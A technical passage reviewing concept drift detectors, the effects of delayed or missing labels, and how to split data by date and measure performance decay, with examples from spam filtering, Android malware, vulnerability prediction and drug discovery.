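where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a false cut at any one step. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length.

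If the same filter has a 10% error rate for 1,000 messages and then jumps to 30%, with δ = 0.002, the difference of 0.2 exceeds ε about 226 messages after the jump. With 10,000 stable messages before the jump, it takes about 215, so a long history doesn't slow ADWIN as it slows DDM. Most software uses a refined threshold that also depends on the variance of the errors, and with an error rate this low it cuts the window sooner. ADWIN also reacts when the error rate falls, whereas DDM detects only a rise.

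### Alarms when only the label frequencies change

A model's error rate depends on how common each label is. If π is the share of positives,

error rate = π (1 − recall) + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)

where specificity is the share of negatives that the model correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a filter has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. When half of all mail is spam, its error rate is 20%. When spam falls to a tenth of mail, its error rate rises to 28%, although it handles spam and legitimate mail exactly as well as before.

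Prati and de Faria tested how often a drop in the share of positives sets off an alarm. They simulated classifiers with fixed recall and specificity, and halfway through each stream they cut the share of positives to a half or a fifth of its earlier value. They then compared the share of runs with at least one alarm to the share when nothing changed. With equal recall and specificity, DDM had no extra false alarms. With a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the share of runs with an alarm rose by up to 70 percentage points.

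Their own detector tracks recall and specificity separately. It updates recall only on positive examples and specificity only on negative ones, so a change in label frequencies doesn't shift either average. The table gives averages over all their simulated settings.

| Detector | Stable runs with a false alarm | Extra runs with an alarm when only label frequencies change | Detects a 0.2 fall in specificity | Detects a 0.2 fall in recall |
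|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM on all errors | 6.5% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| Separate DDM for each class | 20.8% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |
| Recall and specificity, updated by class | 5.4% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |

Both DDM versions used default thresholds, so the high detection rate of the separate DDMs comes partly from raising alarms easily. A fall in recall is hard to detect when positives are rare. In runs of 1,000 examples, the new detector detected the fall 19% of the time with about 25 positives after the change, and 85% of the time with about 250.

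Whether DDM's extra alarms are false depends on the definition of drift. Under the wide definition, a change in P(Y) is concept drift, and the filter in the example does make more mistakes. Prati and de Faria count the alarms as false because the model has not become worse at recognising either class.

### When labels come late or not at all

Error-based detectors need labels soon after the predictions. If a filter handles 100 messages a day and labels take two weeks, every alarm comes 1,400 messages later than it would with immediate labels. That is more than 13 times the detector's own delay in the earlier DDM example. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes these detectors as being of limited use for malware because analysts usually establish the true labels only after a significant delay.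 Replaying an archive with immediate labels can therefore make a detector look faster than it would be in use.

Measured scores are biased when the delay in receiving labels depends on the label or the prediction, and merely out of date when it doesn't. In one simulated run by Prati and de Faria, fraud took 60 steps to confirm and legitimate cases took 5. Recall was 0.859 on the labels that had arrived, but would have been 0.711 with all labels.

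The bias can be larger when the model's decisions determine which labels arrive. Suppose a bank blocks the transactions its model flags and investigates a tenth of them. Of 100 frauds, the model flags 80 and misses 20. The bank eventually learns about all 20 missed frauds but confirms only 8 of the 80 it blocked, so recall appears to be 8/28, or 29%, when it is really 80%.

Prati and de Faria's correction counts an unlabelled example in fractions. If the model flags a transaction and its calibrated probability of fraud is 0.7, the transaction counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. If the label arrives, it replaces the fractions. In simulations where the evaluator had a tenth of the labels for flagged cases, the correction changed the average error in recall from −0.43 to +0.01.

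The correction worked less well on real data. On 284,807 card transactions, with the missing labels simulated, it reduced the error in recall from −0.43 to −0.01 when labels arrived immediately, but only to −0.14 when they were also late. On network connection records, it nearly eliminated the error in recall but left precision about 0.09 too low. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived, but faster for one class than the other, the correction made recall slightly worse. These experiments measured scores rather than alarms, but a detector using the same incomplete labels would start from the same biased counts.

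### What inputs alone cannot show

Without labels, a detector can use only the inputs and what it computes from them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that such a detector cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same, because the distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs depends only on P(X). When the researchers changed only P(Y|X) in their tests, all of their label-free measures stayed exactly the same.

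If only P(Y|X) changes, a fixed model's confidence can't be used to detect the change, because it is computed from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for predicted errors, showing that no summary of a fixed model's predicted errors can detect such a change better than chance.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, express the problem in terms of independence. They treat the time T of an example as a random variable alongside X and Y:

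- There is no input drift if X is independent of T.
- There is no conditional drift if Y is independent of T once X is known.
- There is no concept drift if both hold.

A test on inputs and dates can check only the first condition. With enough data, it can detect any input drift, because general tests of independence exist. The second condition involves Y, so the researcher cannot check it with unlabelled examples, however many they collect.

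Methods without labels are still useful when P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* calls this mixture drift, and a test on the inputs can detect it through the change in P(X). But the two don't always change together, and *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that raising an alarm at every change in the inputs produces many false alarms. Hinder and colleagues suggest using a method that compares distributions to find possible moments of change, then a second test to check each one for conditional drift. The second test needs labels only for examples from around those moments.

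### Why labels do not settle the matter either

Hinder and colleagues also prove that, even with labels, no detector can recognise conditional drift in every possible stream. When inputs are continuous, the same input hardly ever occurs in both periods, so a researcher has to compare the labels of similar inputs. But without further assumptions, the correct label could differ between inputs that are almost identical. A test that never exceeds its permitted false alarm rate under any distribution therefore has no real power to detect drift. Detection becomes possible under restrictions, for example if the data follow Gaussian distributions.

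Tracking errors is not a reliable way to detect a change in P(Y|X), because either can change without the other. Suppose an email filter uses the words of an email but not the sender. A user stops wanting offers from one shop and starts wanting the same number of similarly worded offers from another. The correct label for each shop's emails has changed, but the filter's error rate hasn't, and the best possible filter based on words is the same as before. Conversely, if a filter is accurate on English mail and poor on French, its error rate rises as the share of French mail grows, even though the correct label for every email stays the same. Hinder and colleagues prove that both kinds of mismatch exist for any class of yes-or-no classifiers that has limited complexity and contains enough different models.

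They then measured how often alarms matched conditional drift in streams where they controlled the changes. In a stream that used the Electricity data, a nearest-neighbour classifier with DDM detected the change in labelling 96% of the time. But it also averaged 5.4 alarms out of a possible 7 where nothing changed, and 3.6 out of a possible 4 where only the inputs changed. A rule learner with KSWIN, which applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to windows of errors, did much better on the same data. It detected 84% of the labelling changes and averaged 0.27 alarms where nothing changed and 0.32 where only the inputs changed. But on the Forest Covertype data, the same combination detected only 18% of the labelling changes.

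### A benchmark with injected drift

The most systematic recent comparison is *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, in which Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues report results for 14 detectors on seven real datasets. The data describe road surfaces, electricity prices, forest cover, gas sensors, weather, body posture and a bridge in Venice filmed under changing light. Nobody knows for certain when real datasets drift, so the researchers first shuffled each one to remove any existing drift and then added their own. They chose a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through and changed every later example in one of four ways:

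- Feature filtering removes examples in which one chosen feature is above its earlier median. This is input drift.
- Feature permutation rearranges the columns, so that a value which used to be in one column now appears in another.
- Class prior drift randomly removes examples of one class. This is label drift.
- Class swap gives all examples of one class the label of another, without touching the inputs. This is conditional drift.

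In the abrupt version, the change applied to every example from the starting point on. In the gradual version, the probability that an example was changed rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. The researchers ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, and it received each label immediately after its prediction.

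An alarm counted as correct if it came after the drift began and no more than a set number of examples after the drift was complete. This limit was also between 500 and 2,500 examples. Every other alarm was false, and a drift with no alarm in that window was a miss. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall reflects how many drifts the detector caught, and F1 combines the two as before. The researchers tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh to keep the settings from fitting the test data.

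The table gives F1 for abrupt drift, averaged over the datasets. The last column is the mean of the other four.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
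| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| HDDMA | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| HDDMW | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| STUDD | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| RDDM | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| EWMA | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

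SEED and STEPD did best overall. SEED compares neighbouring blocks of errors, much as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with accuracy on the earlier examples. Even so, SEED caught 58% of class swaps, and its F1 for them was only 0.37. ABCD had somewhat lower scores but the fewest false alarms of the more accurate detectors.

ABCD(X) monitors the inputs without using labels. It detected nearly every abrupt permutation, with an F1 of 0.98. Its F1 for class swaps was zero, as expected in theory, because a swap doesn't change the inputs. Its F1 for feature filtering was only 0.02, even though filtering does change the inputs.

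Most detectors did worse on gradual drift. SEED and STEPD still had the best average ranks for swaps and were at or near the top for permutations. GMA ranked first for feature filtering and DDM for class prior drift, but both did so by raising alarms very often. In the gradual tests, DDM's recall was between 0.69 and 0.89, and its precision was between 0.04 and 0.08. Given the lengths of the streams and the permitted windows, evenly spaced alarms would have had a precision of about 0.11. RDDM, a variant of DDM, caught nearly every gradual drift, but its precision was 0.07 or 0.08, also no better than that of evenly spaced alarms.

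A detector's F1 also depends on the classifier. For class swaps in the Electricity data, Page–Hinkley had an F1 of 0.78 with one boosting method and between 0 and 0.06 with four other classifiers. SEED's F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.82. The detectors ranked broadly similarly across classifiers, but a detector's F1 with one classifier is a poor predictor of its F1 with another.

Shuffling lets the researchers know when drift occurs, but it also removes trends, seasons and runs of similar examples. Real streams have all of these, so detectors may raise more false alarms on timestamped data than they did in the benchmark.

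### Real streams and the Electricity dataset

In a real stream, the moment of drift is usually unknown, and there may not be one. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give the example of a quantity whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the record with the second gives a difference in means of about 5, although the start and end differ by 10. Comparing other windows can give other differences, but none marks the moment of drift, because the mean changes throughout.

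Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Kalný and colleagues didn't know when their malware families had drifted, so they compared their drift measures with the fall in accuracy in the next period and the change in the distribution of the data. More often, researchers retrain the classifier at every alarm and credit the detector with any gain in accuracy. Bifet showed the weakness of this approach in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), where a method that doesn't detect change still improved the classifier's accuracy.

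The Electricity dataset, one of the most widely used in this field, shows how that can happen. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, each labeled by whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Žliobaitė pointed out in 2013 that consecutive labels are usually the same, so a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the previous label does very well. Gower-Winter and colleagues measured the accuracy of this rule and of a simple classifier, naive Bayes, run with and without drift detectors.

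| Method | Electricity | Forest Covertype | Insects (abrupt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 76.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Naive Bayes, restarted by DDM | 82.4% | 79.3% | 61.2% |
| Naive Bayes, restarted by ADWIN | 82.3% | 71.4% | 63.2% |

On the Electricity data, DDM raises the accuracy of naive Bayes by six points, but repeating the last label also does well. The more common label makes up 57.4% of the records, so repetition would be right only about 51% of the time if the labels were independent. A classifier that has just restarted has seen only recent examples, so during a long run of one label it tends to predict that label. Frequent restarts can therefore improve accuracy whether or not the alarms coincide with drift. On the insect data, repetition does badly, and the detectors still add eight to ten points. Even this doesn't prove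 that the alarms came at the right moments, since regular retraining without a detector can also improve accuracy.

The same runs of similar examples also interfere with the alarms, because DDM's formula for s assumes independent errors. On the Electricity data, Prati and de Faria found that the variance of a fading average of a fixed classifier's errors was nine times what independence would imply. The true standard deviation is then three times the assumed one, so a limit of three assumed standard deviations equals only one true standard deviation.

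Their own detector had the same problem. They had set its thresholds on shuffled data, then ran it on the Electricity data and a dataset of flight delays, both in close to their original order. In 68% to 99% of runs, it raised an alarm before they introduced any change. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order eliminated these alarms, but the detector then missed almost all of the changes they introduced. Allowing for the dependence between examples removed only part of the excess alarms. They attribute the rest to real drift already in the data, which their experiment could not separate from the changes they were testing.

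## Splitting a dataset by date

A time split tests a model the way people would use it. But sorting the examples by date and cutting the list in two is not enough, because information about the later period can still get into training, and the test set can be easier than the real task. Most such mistakes raise the score. Some also hide performance decay, a fall in the score as the gap between training and test periods grows. Others make a model appear to decay when it is no worse than before.

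### The three constraints

Many later benchmarks follow rules from research on Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) set three constraints on a fair test.

Every training example must be strictly older than every test example. Otherwise the model can use knowledge of the future. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and one variant in the training set may be enough to recognise many others. A random split of several years of data puts some members of nearly every family in the training set, but in real use new families keep appearing after the detector is trained. Training on recent apps and testing on old ones also makes the test too easy, because recent apps include variants of old families.

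Positive and negative examples need to come from the same periods. Researchers often collect malware from one archive and harmless apps from another. Suppose the malware dates from 2012 and the harmless apps from 2016. Any app that calls an Android function introduced in 2015 must then be harmless, so a classifier can do well by learning which version of Android's programming interface (API) an app uses. This fails in real use because new malware calls new functions too.

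This mistake doesn't always raise the score, because a shortcut learned in training helps only if it also works on the test set. The mistake raised the F1 of both detectors in the original experiments, but in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found that it lowered one detector's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 and barely changed the other's.

The test set must contain a realistic proportion of positives. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of the test apps are malware, its F1 is 0.71. If 90% are malware, its F1 rises to 0.89 because there are fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. Even a model that flags every app gets an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the apps are malware, compared with 0.18 when 10% are. One published detector had an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

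The realistic prevalence is often unclear. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android ranging from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%. Over that range, the F1 of the detector in the example would run from 0.62 to 0.79, so studies with different but defensible assumptions can report quite different scores. Pendlebury and colleagues also kept each month's prevalence between 8% and 12%, which largely prevents label drift from affecting the score. The constraint applies only to the test set, so researchers may train on a higher share of malware, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

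### Which date to use

An example can have several dates. For Android apps, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the date an app was created, the date it was published in an app store, and the date a third party first recorded it. One such third party is VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs.

Attackers can easily change creation dates, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove them by default. Pendlebury and colleagues used creation dates after finding that they matched VirusTotal's first-seen dates for all 25,000 apps they compared. Their apps were from 2014 to 2016, so this check doesn't show that creation dates are reliable in later data.

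Even a correct creation date can be misleading, because old malware goes back into circulation. Chow and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of apps created between 2014 and 2018, using the same sampling rule to draw three samples from the archive as it stood in 2019 and three from the archive in 2025. On average, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014 in the 2025 samples than in the 2019 samples.

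Third-party dates were also poor substitutes for publication dates. Chow and colleagues checked 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. Even after they allowed for delays, VirusTotal's dates for the 2023 malware matched the publication dates no better than random later dates. The researchers recommend using publication dates to estimate how a detector would perform in an app store.

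For software vulnerabilities, the main choice is between the date of the fix and the date of public disclosure. *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) uses the disclosure date because developers often commit a fix weeks or months before the flaw becomes public. Suppose a project commits a fix in March and discloses the flaw in May, and a researcher splits the data at the end of April. Splitting by disclosure date puts the vulnerable function in the test set, whereas splitting by commit date puts it in the training set, even though outsiders generally couldn't have labelled it until May.

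Disclosure dates also have a drawback, because the vulnerable code may be years old when someone finds the flaw. Data ordered by disclosure date therefore reflects changes in what people discover as well as changes in how programmers write code.

A strict split dates each training example by when its label became available and each test example by when the model would have had to classify it. Few studies do this. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and they label their 2014 training apps with settled verdicts. A detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had less reliable labels for that autumn's apps.

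### Keeping later data out of preparation and tuning

Researchers make many choices before training starts, such as which words or features to count, and they should base each one only on data from the training period. In their work on malware detection, Kan and colleagues had more than two million possible features for each app. They trained a linear model on apps from 2014, kept the 10,000 features with the largest weights, and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018. If they had used all five years to choose the features, the list would have favoured those that still separated malware from harmless apps in the test years, which nobody could have known in 2014.

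A vocabulary can leak information in a similar way. A spam filter trained on mail up to 2019 has no entry for a word coined in 2020. If the researcher builds the vocabulary from the whole archive, the new word gets an entry, and the test no longer measures how well the filter handles unknown words. The averages used to rescale numerical features should also come from the training period alone.

The same applies to tuning, in which the researcher tries several settings and keeps the best. Choosing settings by their results on the test set makes the reported score too high, because some of them will have done well there by luck. Pendlebury and colleagues instead fitted models on the first eight months of their training year and compared settings on the last four. They then retrained on the full year with the chosen setting.

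Even when researchers split their dataset by date, a large language model may already have been trained on material in the test set, a problem called contamination. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned phi-2, a language model released in December 2023, on vulnerabilities disclosed from 2018 onwards. They warn that phi-2's original training data probably included public code from most of their test period. They suggest using a model whose training data ends before the test period, or testing only on vulnerabilities disclosed after the model was trained.

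Published benchmarks follow these rules unevenly. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (Viszkok and Hegedűs, 2026) orders JavaScript and TypeScript functions by publication date and uses the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. However, one cleaning step still uses later information. If identical functions have conflicting labels, the dataset keeps the earliest copy labelled vulnerable, so a later discovery can remove a function from the older data. Viszkok and Hegedűs also tested models on a subset with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, although only 9% of the full dataset is vulnerable. In Dou and colleagues' data, the median share of vulnerable functions in a two-month window is 42%. Both the 9% and the 42% are probably far higher than the share in ordinary code.

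Chow and colleagues surveyed Android malware datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of their recommendations. The recommendations go beyond the three *TESSERACT* constraints to include the choice of app shops and the size of the dataset, so these datasets did not necessarily break those constraints.

### Copies on both sides of the split date

Even if a dataset passes every check on dates, the same example can appear both before and after the split. Developers copy a fix into several versions of a program, and copy whole files between projects. A model can label such a copy correctly because it memorized the original during training.

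Copied functions in the test set can hide a decline in a model's performance. Suppose a model is right about 95% of copied functions, while its accuracy on new functions falls from 80% in the first test year to 60% in the third. If half of each year's test set consists of copies, overall accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 77.5%, half the decline on new functions.

Copied functions can also make a model seem to decay when it has not. Suppose its accuracy stays at 80% on new functions and 95% on copies, but the share of copies drops from 50% in the first year to 10% in the third. Overall accuracy then falls from 87.5% to 81.5%.

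Dou and colleagues remove comments and spaces from each function, hash the remaining text, and keep only the earliest function with each hash. This leaves the earliest copy in the training set, where it would have been available at the time, and removes the repeats from the test set. The method misses copies with renamed variables. Viszkok and Hegedűs also standardise formatting and some keywords before comparing functions, which catches more copies but not all.

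Removing every copy can make a test less realistic. Chow and colleagues heard from industry partners that malware still circulates years after it first appeared, so a detector in use does meet old examples. Reporting separate scores with and without copies shows performance on new material as well as something closer to everyday performance.

Related examples can have the same effect as exact copies. Chow and colleagues compared two malware datasets that both satisfy the *TESSERACT* constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored lower on the dataset in which new malware families steadily replaced those from the training year. The other dataset showed no clear trend. This is a likely reason for the difference in scores, but the datasets also drew on different app stores and defined malware differently.

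### Choosing the windows

The simplest design trains a model once and tests it on each later period. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on data from 2014 and tested on every month of 2015 and 2016, so the gap between training and testing grew to two years. This design can show decay directly, but only from one starting point. A split can happen to give a misleading score, for example because little changed in the years after it, which Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". Repeating the test from several starting dates reduces this risk.

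Other designs retrain the model regularly and test it one step ahead. Dou and colleagues divided the years 2018 to 2024 into two-month windows, trained a model on each and tested it on the next. This measures how well a regularly updated model would do. Because the gap between training and test data is always the same, the average score can't show whether performance would fall as the gap grew.

A researcher who retrains regularly must also decide whether to discard old data. Dou and colleagues' models had an average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, of 0.651 when trained on one window and 0.661 when trained on all the data so far. Training on all the data increased the average training time from 8.7 to 138.2 minutes. A growing training set also makes results harder to interpret, because the extra data can keep the score steady despite drift. A window covering a fixed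 period avoids this only if each window contains a similar number of examples. In this dataset, a quarter of the windows had fewer than 531 functions and another quarter had more than 1,394.

The width of the windows matters too. Dou and colleagues repeated the one-window experiment with five widths.

| Window width | Number of tests | Mean macro-F1 | Standard deviation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
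| 1 month | 82 | 0.654 | 0.054 |
| 2 months | 41 | 0.651 | 0.044 |
| 3 months | 27 | 0.667 | 0.033 |
| 6 months | 13 | 0.669 | 0.029 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0.669 | 0.030 |

The mean hardly changes, but performance may still have decayed. A wider window gives the model more training data, but it also increases the average time between a training example and a test example from one month to twelve. The benefit of more data could have cancelled out the harm from the longer gap. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to vary the gap while keeping the training set the same size.

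Narrow test periods show changes in more detail but give noisier scores. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend the narrowest period that still contains enough examples, and use 1,000 as a rule of thumb. If 10% of those are malware, recall is measured on only 100 positives, and a recall of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The number of positives is therefore a better guide to how narrow a period can be than the total number of examples.

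### What random splits are for

Random splits remain useful because they estimate how well a model would do without drift. Pendlebury and colleagues accept cross-validation for this purpose, as long as both classes come from the same periods and the prevalence is realistic. The estimate also provides a baseline for measuring decay. An F1 of 0.70 on next year's data shows little decay if the model scores 0.71 on held-out examples from its own training period, but a large decay if it scores 0.90 on them.

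The time-split score should be compared with a reference score from the training period, not from a shuffle of the whole archive. A model trained on a shuffled archive has learned from later years, so the difference between its score and the time-split score combines the effect of the time gap between training and test data with the benefit of those later examples. The models being compared should also have training sets of the same size.

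Duplicate examples can also distort the reference score. If duplicates tend to appear close together in time, a random sample of the training period will contain many copies of training examples, while the next year's data will contain few. This inflates the reference score and makes the decay look worse than it is.

### The comparison in drug discovery

Drug researchers have compared random and time splits more directly than most. Their models use a molecule's structure to predict how strongly it will act on a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists usually make molecules in series of close variants, or analogues, so a random split puts near-copies of many test molecules in the training set. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes an early warning, the Kubinyi paradox, in which the models with the best cross-validation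 scores did worst on new molecules. One response was to hold out whole classes of similar molecules for testing.

Sheridan (2013) compared several ways of splitting a dataset against true prospective prediction, in which the model predicts results that do not yet exist. Random splits gave scores that were too optimistic, leaving out whole classes gave scores that were too pessimistic, and time splits came closest to prospective performance. Sheridan recommended using time splits in addition to random splits.

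Later research supports the finding about random splits but is less clear about splits by class. In *SIMPD*, Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) tested 138 datasets from Novartis drug projects. Random splits generally gave a higher ROC-AUC than time splits. Splits that reserved the most unusual molecules for testing tended to give a lower ROC-AUC than time splits, but in some datasets they gave a higher one. Landrum and colleagues left out data from routine tests that the company runs across many projects, because those data lack strong trends over time and suit random splits better.

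Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, used 15 datasets from the drug company Merck. They set aside the most recently tested molecules, split the rest in 15 ways, and checked how well each split predicted performance on the later molecules. They measured performance as the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. All 15 methods were too optimistic on average. The two best methods held out whole clusters of similar molecules and had a median error of about +0.02. The worst method had a median error of about +0.22, and random splits fell in between. The two best methods were still off by more than 0.10 in seven datasets. They used ten clusters for every dataset, and a different number might have changed the result.

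The largest gap comes from Almendra and Falcao (2026), *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*. They classified molecules as active or inactive using public data on 14 protein targets. They chose test molecules either at random or by latest publication date, then removed close analogues of the training molecules from each test set. Similarity in the table runs from 0 to 1 and compares a typical test molecule with the nearest training molecule.

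| Test set | Mean MCC | Median similarity to nearest training molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random, reduced to the size of the next set | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Random, without close analogues | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Newest molecules | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Newest molecules, without close analogues | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Removing close analogues from the random test set reduces the difference between the random and time splits by a little under half. Almendra and Falcao conclude that time adds a difficulty beyond that of unfamiliar structures. Their data only partly support this, because the newest molecules were much less similar to the training data than the molecules left after filtering. Unfamiliar structures could therefore explain more of the fall in performance than this comparison shows. A change in the share of active molecules probably doesn't explain the fall, since the mean ROC-AUC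 also fell, from 0.93 to 0.70.

Cross-validation within the older data gave a mean MCC of 0.73, so it did not reveal the fall. Almendra and Falcao kept the newest molecules out of model selection, but they shuffled the older ones when choosing settings. Testing the settings on the last part of the training period might have revealed the problem earlier.

Performance may fall by a different amount within a single drug project. Landrum and colleagues point out that chemists within a project design later molecules using results from earlier ones, so the old and new molecules are related. Public databases combine papers from different groups, and the publication dates don't preserve that connection.

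## Measuring whether performance falls as the gap grows

A time split produces one score for each test period. To conclude that performance decays, a researcher has to show that scores fall because the gap grows, not because some years have better training data or harder test data. This requires scores for several training periods as well as several test periods.

### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti arrange these scores in a drift matrix, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The matrix below shows invented accuracies, in percent, for four spam filters, each trained on the same number of emails from a single year. On the diagonal, where the training and test years match, the filters are tested on emails held out from training.

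| Trained on | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2017 | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 90 | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| 2017 | 88 | 88 | 84 | 80 |
| 2018 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 82 |
| 2019 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Two rules generate all the numbers. Performance falls by two points for each year between the training and test data, whether the training data is older or newer, and each year's mail is two points harder to classify than the previous year's.

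The top row shows one fixed filter, whose accuracy drops by 12 points in three years. Only half of that drop is decay. The rest comes from harder mail, which also lowers the scores of newly trained filters, from 90 on the diagonal in 2016 to 84 in 2019. In the bottom row, the 2019 filter scores 84 on every year because the older mail is easier, which exactly offsets the accuracy lost to the time gap. A fixed model can likewise look stable despite decay if later test data happen to be easier.

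Reading down a column avoids this problem because every filter is tested on the same mail. On mail from 2019, the filter trained that year scores 84 and the one trained in 2016 scores 78, so the three-year gap lowers the score by six points. The share of spam is also the same for every filter, so label drift in the test data can't affect the comparison.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, used this fixed-test design for eight language tasks and found that the loss varied greatly between tasks. They kept the training sets for each task about the same size and repeated the comparison for several test periods. They then reduced each matrix to one number, the temporal degradation (TD) score. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, they calculate

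D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

and fit a straight line to D as t′ varies. The sign factor makes the loss negative for models trained before the test period and positive for those trained after it, so that one line can run through both. For the 2019 column, D is −6, −4, −2 and 0, which gives a slope of 2. The other three columns also have a slope of 2, so the TD score is two points per year, the cost of distance in the invented data.

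Random variation gives a positive TD score even when there is no decay, because Luu and colleagues take the absolute value of each column's slope before averaging. They also use a Wald test, which compares the slope with its standard error, to check whether the slope differs from zero. The usual form of this test treats the points as independent, but cells in the same column of a drift matrix share a test set and cells in the same row share a training set. The p-values may therefore be too small.

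A single slope also hides any difference between how fast performance falls on older data and how fast it falls on newer data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this difference for pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of general text. They pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, fine-tuned each one on every training year of five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, and tested it on every test year. Performance fell when the test data were either older or newer than the pretraining data, but it fell more steeply when they were newer. Anyone who needs to know how a model will do on future data should therefore calculate the slope for newer data separately.

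In the same experiment, performance fell by an average of 2.8 points with a one-year gap between fine-tuning and test data, and by another 0.4 with a one-year gap between pretraining and test data. Fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test data did not remove the loss from the pretraining gap. Longpre and colleagues warn that this complicates comparisons between old and new language models. Scores on an old test set can understate a new model's ability, and a new test set can seem unusually hard because the models tested on it are old.

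### What a growing training set adds

Comparing scores down a column assumes that each year's training data is equally useful. Suppose there is no decay, but each year's mail is four points harder than the last and each year's training data is worth two points more, perhaps because the labels have become more accurate. The filter trained on 2016 mail would still score 90, 86, 82 and 78. Every other cell on or above the diagonal would also match the matrix, so no analysis of those cells could separate the two explanations.

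The cells below the diagonal, where a filter is tested on mail older than its training data, help to show whether distance in time is what lowers the scores. If training data improved over the years and performance did not decay, the 2019 filter would score 96 on mail from 2016, but in the matrix it scores 84.

A training set that grows every year has much the same effect as training data that improves every year. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on all the data up to a cut-off date, as many organisations do when they retrain. If the archive receives the same amount of mail each year, the 2019 filter has four times as much training data as the 2016 filter. Its advantage on 2019 mail then comes partly from newer data and partly from more data. The cells below the diagonal no longer help, because the 2019 filter has also trained on mail from 2016.

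Reading across a row avoids this problem, since one model has one training set, but it brings back the differences in test difficulty. To measure the effect of the gap itself, a researcher can draw training samples of equal size from each period. The cumulative design is still useful for estimating how much an organisation would lose if it stopped updating its model.

### Decay as a difference between averages

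Holzinger and Colletti summarise a drift matrix M with three numbers, where i is the training period and j is the test period:

- The in-distribution score is the mean of the diagonal cells M_ii.
- The future score is the mean of all cells with j > i.
- Decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score. For measures where lower is better, such as squared error, the subtraction is reversed.

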